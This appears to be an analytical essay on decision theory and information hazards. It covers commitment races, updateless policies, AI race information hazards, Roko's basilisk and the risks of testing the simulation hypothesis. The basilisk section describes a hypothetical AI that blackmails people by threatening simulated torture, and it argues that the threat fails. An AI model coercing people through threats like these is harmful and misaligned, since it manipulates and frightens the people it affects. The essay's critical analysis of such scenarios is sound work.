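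The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can clash. In a simple case, two agents have $100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all of it, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $67 and the second about $33, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the first agent has bound itself to insist on $67 and the second on $50, their demands add up to $117 and they get nothing, each believing that the other demanded too much.

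One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a clumsy commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent might well see the danger if it thought for longer, but the race rewards it for thinking less. A second objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats or give in to them. Kokotajlo answers that a program could bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and could more easily convince others that it had. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against or have little reputation to lose. A third objection is that an agent gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

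The argument is entirely theoretical and depends heavily on what the players expect of each other. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. In the chicken example, once s is above 2/11, or about 18 percent, committing blindly is worse than losing for certain. Players are therefore tempted to race only if they think most of their rivals are still uncommitted and willing to yield. A player who expects many stubborn opponents has good reason to look before committing.

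### Learning a fact without being exploitable through it

Colin could learn the state without harm if he first bound himself to L in a way that Ruth could check. She would then play B, and they would get 2 each. This is an updateless policy because his choice in this game wouldn't depend on what he learned. He could still use the information for any other purpose.

The same idea seems to protect a player from being harmed by information in general. Suppose other players respond to an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in each situation it might face. A new source of information adds policies that use it and leaves the old ones available, since the agent can still act as if the information had never arrived. The best policy in the larger set therefore can't be worse than the best in the smaller one. Good's theorem rests on the same argument, applied to acts rather than policies.

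Yudkowsky holds that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, unless an opponent would punish it simply for knowing, even though doing so leaves the opponent worse off. A criminal can gain by killing a witness, but this isn't a counterexample, because the criminal is afraid that the witness will talk. If the witness could prove that they never would, killing them would achieve nothing.

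Real witnesses can't prove that, and Colin can't easily prove that he will play L. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the commitment binding. The protection is easier to imagine for programs that can read each other's code.

An updateless policy can be strange to follow. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a being that can predict people's choices tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $100. On tails it pays $1,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying seems to gain nothing, but an updateless agent still pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

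*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* extends this case to repeated visits. The being comes back a week later, explains that it is using the same toss, and asks for another $100. The agent still acts on its original beliefs, which make heads and tails equally likely, so it pays again. After a year of weekly visits, the agent would have paid $5,200 for the sake of a tails result that it knows never happened. Under the open-minded version of the policy, the agent can correct its starting beliefs when it becomes aware of possibilities it had missed.

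In reply to the general defense of such policies, Martín Soto argues that they don't remove the difficulty. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can respond well to that fact, but others who foresee the response can exploit it. Ignoring the fact when acting prevents this exploitation but also keeps the agent from adapting. Soto argues that every agent faces this tradeoff for every kind of information, and that the right balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

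Suppose two updateless drivers each begin 95 percent sure that the other will yield. Given those beliefs, going straight whatever happens has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, so each adopts that policy. Each then sees the other coming, but neither swerves because the policy was not to react, and they crash, with a payoff of −10 each. A driver who responded to what they saw would have swerved and survived, losing the game with a payoff of −1.

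Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the harm by learning everything first and deciding afterward which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, and a rival could exploit it in the same way. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the learning would have made no difference.

One compromise is for an agent to react to the results of its own reasoning but not to observations. This would at least never give the agent a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that it would be stable, since other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they think. He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem. Being smarter makes it easier for a player to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of itself, and bargaining with equally clever rivals may be more like playing against the copy.

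Soto accepts that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, so the dispute is mainly about what the agent's policy guarantees. Learning never makes the agent worse off, as judged by its original beliefs. But if those beliefs were badly wrong, the policy can still lead to disaster, and it stops the agent from using the facts that would have warned it. The defense seems right for an agent with good starting beliefs whose policy others can verify. Nobody has a general method for ensuring that two rivals start with beliefs good enough to keep them from crashing.

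London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under fairly broad conditions an agent can expect to gain by clarifying what it wants, even in conflicts where learning facts about the world might hurt it. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. They see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If they had committed themselves to fighting for the whole fruit before working this out, they would have missed an arrangement that suited both.

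### Commitments that take effect later

Another approach changes how commitments work instead of changing the agents. One proposed protocol lets everyone learn after they commit but before the commitment binds them.

The agents would register commitments with a shared institution, such as a blockchain or an international body, which would record the time of each. Every commitment would be provisional for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent that made the commitment would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and would open the seal only after the period ends. Of two agents, the one that registered later could make its decision depend on the earlier one's, but the earlier one normally could not make its decision depend on the later one's.

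In the game of chicken, suppose Alice registers "I will go straight" one second into the race, and Bob registers the same a second later, before he has seen hers. With ordinary commitments, they would crash. Here, Bob has time to notice the clash and submit a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps hers, so Bob's lapses and he swerves.

Sealing the decisions stops Alice and Bob from starting a second race to announce that they won't back down. Anyone who learns a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages Alice and Bob from leaking theirs. The protocol also allows bargains. Bob might offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her a little if she stops too. If both prefer this to her winning outright, she can make her withdrawal depend on Bob keeping his offer.

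The protocol makes a tie less likely to end in a crash, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being first, because Alice still wins by registering a second earlier. Bob could also refuse to give way in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness, and a trusted go-between could vouch for a sealed decision and make it credible too early.

The registry's most serious limitation is that it works only if agents make their commitments inside it. A driver who has thrown away the steering wheel can't withdraw the commitment, whatever the registry's rules. Participants could punish anyone who committed elsewhere, but punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. A registry also doesn't help agents who never meet and only reason about what the other would do.

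### Knowing how close a rival is

Rivals racing to build a dangerous technology may want to know how far the others have got. That knowledge could calm them or make them more reckless, and in models of these races the possible harm falls on everyone, including those who know.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) builds on a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the earlier model, each team decides how much of its capability to give up for safety, and the team with the most capability left wins. The winner's technology then either works or causes a disaster, and a disaster is less likely the more capability the winner gave up.

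Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.3, and the rival takes no precautions. If the leader knows this, it can give up almost 0.6 of its capability for safety and still win, which leaves a risk of disaster of about 40 percent. If the rival's capability is 0.85 instead, a leader determined to win can give up only about 0.05, and the risk is about 95 percent. A team that doesn't know the gap has to choose one level of safety for both cases.

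Armstrong and colleagues found that when the teams are hostile enough to each other, learning more about everyone's capabilities raises the risk. Emery and colleagues attribute much of this result to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory, whereas in real races a team that is slightly behind may still win by luck. They add a parameter for how decisive a lead is and compare races in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to the team that has them, or public.

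Public knowledge has two opposite effects in their model. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and teams that discover they are close cut corners. When a small lead is decisive, the second effect is stronger and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains a team less, and public knowledge is often safer. The draft therefore doesn't support a general rule for or against revealing progress. Someone deciding whether to reveal it would first have to estimate how much a small lead is worth, and rivals may act on an overestimate.

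The risk also grows if the losing teams' technology, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. Losing teams tend to be the weaker ones, which take fewer precautions, and each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

Emery and colleagues mention the race for the atomic bomb, in which the physicist Edward Teller feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged delay for more calculations. They attribute the American preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Better information might have helped, but they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

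## Roko's basilisk: a threat said to reach only those who know of it

Schelling's riot soldiers are hard to threaten because no message can reach them. In July 2010 a writer called Roko described a threat that nobody would have to send. It would endanger only people who had worked out what a powerful future AI might do to them, or who had read Roko's post. Readers later called the idea Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

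### The post and its deletion

Roko was writing on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would have after further moral progress. *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's later account, quotes Roko's worry that such an AI might have bound itself to punish people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. The AI would do this out of benevolence, because fear might make people build it sooner, and the sooner they built it, the more of them it could help.

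RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a detailed account from a wiki hostile to LessWrong, dates the post to July 23. Roko also suggested a cheap way for donors to escape the threat, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of them would win, and Roko thought this would count as keeping their side of the bargain.

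Yudkowsky replied furiously and called Roko an idiot. He wrote that a distant blackmailer could gain a motive to carry out its threat only if someone thought about it in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to do so. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He banned the topic from the site, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

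In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario correct. He was shocked that Roko believed the idea would get people tortured for thinking about it and promptly published it anyway. He also feared that some unknown variant might work. Since reading about any version had no benefit, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He has since called removing it "a huge mistake".

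This explanation is consistent with Yudkowsky's original comment, which was easy to misread. He wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Readers could fairly conclude that he saw some danger in the post, but not that he accepted Roko's account of the danger.

### How the ban spread the idea

The ban created an attention hazard. A few months later, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki, having inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that people on LessWrong believed the argument. RationalWiki remained the main source on the basilisk for several years because LessWrong's members could not discuss it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

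The deletions also made it harder to reassure people. RationalWiki says that the censored discussions were generally full of counterarguments, and that distressed LessWrong readers began emailing RationalWiki's editors for help. One LessWrong member protested by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely every time a moderator censored a post, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

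Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) argues that Yudkowsky's response to Roko was wrong whether or not the idea was dangerous. If someone might have repaired Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have scolded him loudly in a public thread. If nobody could, continuing to ban discussion of it was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards with care. LessWrong members commenting in *Todays xkcd* agreed that trying to suppress the discussion had been a mistake.

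The episode's lesson about secrecy in general is less clear. One reader of Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, so the well-known failures may be exceptions. But this attempt was unlikely to work, because many people had already read Roko's post and everyone else could see from an angry public reply that there was something to look for.

### Who believed what

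The most common misconception about the basilisk is that LessWrong's members accepted it. Bensinger says that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points, and LessWrong notes that the articles claiming otherwise cite no evidence apart from the moderation. The misconception persists. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) still describes the thought experiment as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". These groups have discussed it a great deal, but that doesn't mean they believe it.

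A few people did take it seriously. RationalWiki quotes a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's research institute who in 2013 called people foolish for not doing so. It also reports a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong readers whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 8.8 percent said yes, 11.8 percent said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4 percent said no. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures may not represent the whole community. A yes also doesn't show that someone believed the argument, because people can feel anxious about an argument they think is wrong.

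Roko argued that nobody should build such an AI, because it would threaten people. He is also mistakenly thought to have been trying to frighten people into donating. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger traces the confusion to a slip in logic, since "If we build this AI, it will punish those who didn't help" can equally be a reason to help or a reason not to build the AI.

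### Blackmail without contact

Roko relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were determining the result of a calculation that other agents may also be running.

Suppose two players must each cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the other player does. But a player facing an exact copy of itself knows they will both make the same choice, so it can get only $10 or $1. Timeless decision theory therefore recommends cooperating. The copies don't need to communicate, and one could make its choice centuries after the other.

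LessWrong has an example of how the same link might permit blackmail. Alice lives before Bob and knows exactly what program he will run once someone builds him. The program does things she likes if she has left Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay, even though he has never contacted her. If Bob followed causal decision theory, she could see from his program that he would not punish her, because her decision would already be in the past.

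Put the AI in Bob's place and everyone alive today in Alice's, and the argument runs:

1. A future AI will want people to have built it sooner.
2. It will be able to punish those who knew this and did not help.
3. People today can foresee that it would do so.
4. The foreseen punishment therefore moves them to help now, which gives the AI its reason to punish.

If all this were right, ignorance would be complete protection. Someone who has never thought about the AI can't foresee its punishment, so the threat can't have influenced them, and the AI would gain nothing from a policy of punishing them. Roko thought it would particularly target people who had considered this argument, since they had the best chance of imagining how it would reason. Reading the post would then put a person at risk.

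### Would the threat move anyone?

The AI's wish to exist sooner is the most plausible part of the argument, at least for an AI that wants to save lives. Its ability to punish is more doubtful. Most of the people concerned might be long dead, so the AI would have to punish simulated copies of them. RationalWiki objects that the information needed for an accurate copy would no longer exist. The threat also has no force against someone who neither regards a copy's suffering as their own nor cares about it for some other reason.

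Even people who believed in the threat might not respond by helping. Roko foresaw the punishment and concluded that nobody should build the AI. Yudkowsky said that if he expected a particular design to torture people who had not helped, he would build a different one. A threat that turns the people most likely to build the AI against it does little to get it built. Roko's AI was also supposed to share human values, and most people strongly object to torture.

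The commenters on LessWrong mostly made a simpler objection. Once the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them would use up resources and couldn't make the AI exist any earlier.

Timeless decision theory offers a possible answer. If people's choices depended on whether the AI was the kind that punishes, it might do better overall by being that kind, just as a player does better by cooperating with its copy. But Yudkowsky points out that the AI would do better still if people believed in the punishment and the AI never carried it out, since it would get just as much help without using resources to punish anyone. It has a reason to punish only if people can tell whether it really would.

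Alice can tell because she knows Bob's program, but nobody knows the program of an AI that does not exist yet. A frightened donor in 2010 would have imagined the same AI whether or not the real one was going to punish anyone, so the real AI's conduct can't have caused the donation. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

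This seems to me the strongest objection.

The obstacle holds even if timeless decision theory is correct. It doesn't require people to be brave, but it does depend on their remaining ignorant. Yudkowsky worried that naming it might help someone get around it, and he kept other objections to himself for the same reason.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a forum post, proposes a version in which the punishment happens in the present. The reader may already be one of the AI's simulations, and will suffer for deciding not to help. The post supposes that perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers whether to help such an AI in the ordinary world, while almost everyone does in a universe that these AIs have filled with simulated people pondering it. Considering the question would then favor the simulated universe over the ordinary world by a factor of 10,000.

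That factor multiplies whatever probability the second hypothesis had to begin with, so a probability of one in a billion rises only to about one in 100,000. According to the post, the same reasoning would also support any theory in which the universe is full of minds thinking one's present thoughts. Its author later doubted the inference altogether, because each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is *me*.

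### What refusing costs

Yudkowsky's original comment also suggested a general defense of accepting fair bargains with distant agents and ignoring all their threats. If a blackmailer can foresee that someone will refuse, it gains nothing by threatening them. This is an updateless policy, and whether it works depends on how well the blackmailer can predict the refusal.

Suppose a blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *a* whether a person would pay. It threatens only people it expects to pay, demanding 100 and inflicting a loss of 1,000 on any who refuse. Someone who always pays is threatened whenever the prediction is right, and so loses 100*a* on average. Someone who always refuses is threatened only when the prediction is wrong, and so loses 1,000(1 − *a*) on average.

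| Chance of a correct prediction | Average cost of always paying | Average cost of always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 200 |
| 0.91 | 91 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10 |

A policy of refusing is little use against a blackmailer who can't recognize it. Refusing is the better policy only if 1,000(1 − *a*) is less than 100*a*, so *a* must be above 10/11, or about 0.91.

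The required accuracy also rises with the severity of the punishment. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, refusing is better only when the blackmailer is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Roko's AI threatens something terrible, so the advice to ignore blackmail isn't enough to show that ignoring the basilisk is safe.

But the table assumes that the blackmailer always carries out its threats, and an AI that can't connect its punishments with anyone's choices has no reason to do so. Suppose it predicts no better than a coin toss and carries out only a share *t* of its threats. Refusing then leads to an average loss of 500*t*, and paying to a loss of 50, so refusing is better as long as *t* is below one in ten. With the larger punishment, refusing is better only if *t* is below one in 10,000. The calculation doesn't determine *t*, though someone who accepts the objections about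 bluffing may well think *t* is lower than that.

### Can a person really refuse?

People, unlike programs, can't reliably bind themselves to a policy. Once a threat has arrived, paying 100 is better than losing 1,000, and someone who has sworn never to pay may give in when frightened. Some worried readers add that their resolution to refuse came too late, because they learned about that policy only after they had thought about the basilisk.

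An imperfect resolution to refuse still helps against an accurate blackmailer. Suppose someone gives in one time in five, and the blackmailer predicts what they will do each time with 99 percent accuracy. That person loses about 28 on average (a fifth of 99 plus four-fifths of 10), compared with 10 for someone who never gives in and 99 for someone who always does.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a different game, in which two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other player demanded $6 and Yudkowsky thought $5 was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The other player would then expect slightly less than $5 on average, so Yudkowsky can make the demand unprofitable without refusing it every time.

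It also doesn't matter if someone resolves late to refuse the threat. A good predictor forecasts what a person will actually do, including a refusal that starts today. If the AI's forecast is too poor to detect that refusal, its threat can't depend on the person's choice in the way the argument requires.

Weakness of will also works against the blackmailer. Obeying Roko's AI means donating for years, which takes far more persistence than doing nothing. Someone who can't stick to a resolution to refuse probably can't stick to a resolution to give away all their spare income. RationalWiki adds that people don't have to obey a decision theory. If following a theory would mean ruining their lives for an imaginary blackmailer, they can take that as evidence against the theory.

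Decision theorists have not settled how an ideal agent should treat blackmail. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that timeless or updateless agents would give in, or formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. But a threatened person doesn't need a complete theory to notice that the blackmailer has not made contact, stated a demand or shown that it can exist.

### The machine with the opposite demand

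Even a tiny chance of an enormous punishment can seem to outweigh any ordinary sacrifice. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as believers because a finite sacrifice is negligible compared with an eternity in heaven or hell. Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* discusses the basilisk as implicit religion, a secular commitment that takes a religious form.

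The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe out of calculation. Yudkowsky made the same reply in the original discussion, pointing out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to Roko's. Such an AI might punish everyone who helped Roko's. In 2020 Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said it failed for this reason.

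Let *x* be the probability that an AI will punish a person for not helping, and *y* the probability that one will punish them for helping. If either punishment costs 1,000,000 and helping costs 100, helping is worth

1,000,000(*x* − *y*) − 100.

So helping makes sense only if *x* exceeds *y* by more than one in 10,000. A larger punishment lowers that threshold, but it also makes helping more disastrous if *y* is larger than *x*.

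A defender of the basilisk can say that *x* is probably larger. Many people have heard of an AI that punishes those who don't help, and almost any AI would benefit from help in coming into existence, whereas the opposite threat sounds contrived. But how well known a story is today has little to do with which AI someone eventually builds. Helping to build one AI may also prevent another, which then has as much reason to threaten the helpers as the first has to threaten everyone else. It is also unclear what counts as help, since a donation to safety research might bring a benevolent AI closer or might delay whichever AI would otherwise have come first.

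*x* and *y* may still not be exactly equal, and with stakes this large a slight difference would matter. But nobody can estimate the difference or even tell which is larger. Someone who acted on their latest hunch would have to change their mind whenever they heard a more vivid story. The only figure in the formula that they know is the 100, which counts against helping.

### Distress without a working threat

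The basilisk has frightened people even though the threat almost certainly doesn't work. Roko wrote in his post that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had already had terrible nightmares about the possibility. Roko later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and put the chance of harm to himself at around 1 in 500. According to RationalWiki, some people were seriously distressed even when they were fairly sure the idea was silly.

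Like Bob, who drinks sea water because he trusts a scripture, these readers can come to harm even if what they believe is false. So Yudkowsky had two reasons for deleting the post, the possible threat and the distress, and he wrote in his notice that the distress would be sufficient even if the argument was false. The distress was a reasonable ground for a warning label but a weaker one for removing the replies, which might have calmed the people he was trying to protect.

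Someone who already believes in the basilisk would be wrong to give money to appease it. The money won't make them safer if the argument fails. If the argument somehow works, it does so because people pay, so paying creates the motive for the threat. They may still have good reasons to fund AI research or safety work, but they should be willing to give the same amount if they had never heard of the basilisk.

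Other precautions are no better. RationalWiki says that some LessWrong members tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI could not reconstruct them. They would certainly have lost those records, only to prevent a copy that the AI probably couldn't make and had no reason to punish.

Examining the argument closely is safer than a frightened reader may think. Even on Yudkowsky's view, the danger would come from modeling a particular AI accurately enough for its conduct to depend on one's own, and reading objections to the idea doesn't bring anyone close to doing that. If a reader no longer finds the argument convincing but is still afraid, more decision theory is unlikely to help. RationalWiki recommends spending time with people outside the community and talking about other things, or seeing a therapist, who will know how to treat an anxiety that the patient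 already recognizes as unreasonable.

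## Testing whether the world is a simulation

Roko's threat was supposed to apply to people who imagined a future AI accurately enough, while the danger that the philosopher Preston Greene describes would come from a successful experiment. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), Greene argues that physicists should not test whether our world is a computer simulation, because whoever is running it might switch it off if the test succeeded.

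People take the idea that we might be simulated seriously in large part because of an argument Bostrom published in 2003. He concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can simulate conscious people, almost all that could do so choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Suppose only one civilization in 1,000 simulates its own past, but each one that does runs a million simulated histories. Simulated histories then outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1, and people who can't tell which kind they are in should think they are probably simulated. The argument assumes that a computer could produce consciousness.

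In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns a "substantial probability" to our being simulated but declines to name a figure. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom of about 20 percent and one by the philosopher David Chalmers of about 25 percent.

### Why a discovery might end the study

Greene begins with what researchers already use simulations for. A historian studying the causes of the First World War can't rerun 1914, but with enough computing power could simulate many histories with slightly different starting conditions and see how often the war breaks out. Such a study is informative only if the simulated people behave as real people would have.

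If simulated physicists discover that they are simulated, and the news changes the course of events, the simulated history will contain an upheaval that the real one lacked, and the historian can no longer trust its results. Changing the simulated laws of physics or the people's minds to undo the damage would also distort the results. Programmers today usually find it simpler and safer to stop and restart a faulty program than to modify it while it runs, and Greene suggests that the simulators might do the same.

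In the *New York Times* column *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Greene (2019) compares this to a drug trial. If the patients find out who is getting the placebo, the trial is pointless and the researchers have to cancel it.

The discovery would be a direct information hazard that works through other agents' reactions, like Colin's knowledge of the coin. Greene thinks the danger comes from observations that only simulated people could make. Arguing about the simulation hypothesis isn't dangerous on this view, because people in an unsimulated world would make the same arguments. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes undeniable glitches from philosophical speculation.

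Greene likens the experiments to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If nothing happens, the player has learned little, and if the gun fires, the player is dead. Similarly, no experiment can show that the world is not simulated, since a program could produce any observation. The results are therefore "interesting only when they are dangerous". Greene thinks that unless the rewards were extreme, nobody would approve a particle-collider experiment on such terms, even with only a 0.001 percent chance of disaster.

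Each step of the argument is a guess about simulators no one has observed. Greene accepts that a simulation run for entertainment might continue after the people in it discovered they were simulated, and that one designed to study that discovery would. But the argument requires only a serious possibility that ours is an ordinary research simulation.

### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

The experiment that prompted Greene's warning came from nuclear physics. Physicists already simulate volumes of space a few quadrillionths of a meter across by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what people would notice if their whole universe ran on a simple cubic grid of this kind.

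On such a grid, moving along an axis is different from moving diagonally, so the relation between a particle's energy and momentum depends slightly on its direction. The effect is noticeable only at enormous energies, so Beane and colleagues looked to cosmic rays, the most energetic particles known. Ordinary physics already limits these energies. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in space, explains that protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation that fills the universe. A grid would also impose its own maximum energy, and a coarser grid would impose a lower one.

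Cosmic rays become scarce at roughly the energy ordinary physics predicts, so Beane and colleagues conclude that the points of any grid must be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ meters apart. If the spacing is close to that limit, the directions of the highest-energy rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much finer, the background radiation would slow the rays before they could reveal the grid.

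They also point out that physicists' current simulations routinely correct for much of the distortion a grid causes, so probably only the very earliest universe simulations would be detectable this way. Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a universal grid, since they could fill in details only where someone was looking, as video games do. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) argues from the energy information requires that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation, and Bostrom makes the same reply. This reply defends the simulation hypothesis but undermines the test, since a simulation that uses little enough energy to escape Vazza's objection probably has no grid to find.

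A cubic pattern wouldn't prove that we are simulated, either, because space might be grainy in an unsimulated world too. Physicists have proposed theories of that kind. Greene overlooks this possibility when he argues that an anomaly would settle the matter because it would be either a real feature of a simulated world or an illusion created by the program. The discovery would probably start a long dispute, which might reduce its effect on history.

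In 2019 Greene wrote that nobody had yet conducted any of the proposed experiments, but Turchin and colleagues, writing the same year, counted two. One was the cosmic-ray work, which drew its limit from existing observations. The other measured how often radiation flips bits in computer memory. If that radiation came from the simulators' world, moving a computer into a shielded bunker would not change the error rate. The rate fell significantly, so the radiation comes from our world, a boring result in Greene's terms.

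### Simulations inside simulations

Greene's second warning is about building simulations of our own ancestors. A computer in the real world ultimately has to do every calculation that a simulated computer does. If simulated people build simulations whose inhabitants build more, the demand grows without limit. The simulators' simplest remedy is to stop any simulation that starts one of its own. The harm here is triggered by building a simulation rather than by knowing something, since the simulators would be saving computing power and wouldn't care what anyone believed.

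Greene illustrates the choice with Margaret, a computer scientist who can run simulations of her own past, say a million. Her program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. If all the Margarets reason alike and run it, the real one gains 1 and the million simulated ones each lose 1, so the average result is almost −1. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore not run it.

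Margaret gets no stable recommendation from causal decision theory. The surer she is that she will run the program, the surer she should be that she is simulated and that running it will kill her. But once she is sure that she will refrain, running it looks safe again. Greene thinks she should refrain, and that she can take comfort from doing so, because if the real Margaret would refrain for the same reasons, then nobody ever ran the program and she is real.

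*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* applies this reasoning to whole civilizations. Any civilization that might be simulated has a selfish reason not to run simulations, so probably few do, and we are probably not in one. *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's annotated bibliography of the debate, objects that the restraint would have to be nearly universal. In the example above, 999 civilizations out of 1,000 abstained, and simulated histories still outnumbered real ones by 1,000 to 1.

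The danger may also be smaller than Greene suggests. Bostrom notes that simulators could limit how much computing power a simulated civilization uses, or end the simulation without ending the people in it. Thomas (2024) denies in *Simulation Expectation* that running simulations ourselves must raise the odds that we are in one. Still, Greene's second warning is easier to believe than the first, because it requires only that the simulators run short of resources, not that they care what we find out.

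### A chain of "even if" replies

Two philosophers have responded to Greene's warning about experiments. They offer a series of arguments, each meant for readers who were not convinced by the one before.

They first suggest that the simulators may be simulated themselves. If so, the simulators would want to know what happens when simulated people find out, and might even shut down simulations where that seemed unlikely. The simulators must be real if there is only one level of simulation, but the chance falls to half with two levels and keeps falling as more are added. This assumes that we are equally likely to be on any level. If simulators usually stop simulations within simulations, most simulated people live on the first level and their simulators are real. Even if some simulators are curious about such discoveries, others may be studying something else, such as the events of 1914.

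The two critics also argue that the discovery would change little even if the simulators care only about unsimulated worlds. People would still face wars and climate change, and many already believe that someone created the world. This seems plausible for the first few months but less certain over the decades or centuries a historian might want to study, since nobody knows how religious or political movements would respond.

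Even if history did change, the simulators could learn something about their own world by watching, because an unsimulated world could go through the same upheaval if a faulty experiment convinced everyone that they were simulated. But the original study would still be compromised. Similarly, if patients in a drug trial discover which treatment they are getting, researchers may learn something about the effects of that discovery, but they can no longer get a reliable answer about the drug.

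The experiment might also crash the program or disturb its laws. The critics reply that only a terribly written program would allow this, and that such a program could fail at any moment anyway. The reply is convincing for cosmic rays, because they strike the atmosphere whether or not anyone studies them. It is weaker if the program fills in details only when someone looks, since an unusual measurement would then require an unusual calculation.

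Finally, a rule against even remote dangers can't settle whether to run the experiment. There is a remote chance that running it would lead to our destruction, but it is also possible that the simulators are waiting for us to make the discovery, so the rule would require us both to run the experiment and not to run it.

The critics conclude that experiments are dangerous only if every one of their arguments is mistaken. If each of the first four had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are wrong would be about 1 in 600. The real chance could be higher, because the first three aren't independent: they all depend on what interests the simulators. The arguments give good reason to think termination is unlikely, but so much is at stake that the size of the remaining risk also matters.

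Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) gives a simpler reply to Greene's argument. Simulators who watch us closely enough to notice the discovery would also have read Greene's column, and could fake the results of any experiment they didn't want to succeed. They have probably run thousands of other worlds that reached the same stage. Simulators who aren't watching may learn of the discovery only after their study is over, when there is nothing left to stop. Greene's argument therefore needs something like simulators who use an automatic check to stop spoiled runs because restarting is easier than repair.

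Bostrom agrees that simulators could fake the results, and thinks this makes a clear test hard to design. He also shares Greene's view that we should probably not run such a test even if one existed. He compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it can't work, and would be even more foolish if there were a chance of success.

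### A danger that nobody can measure

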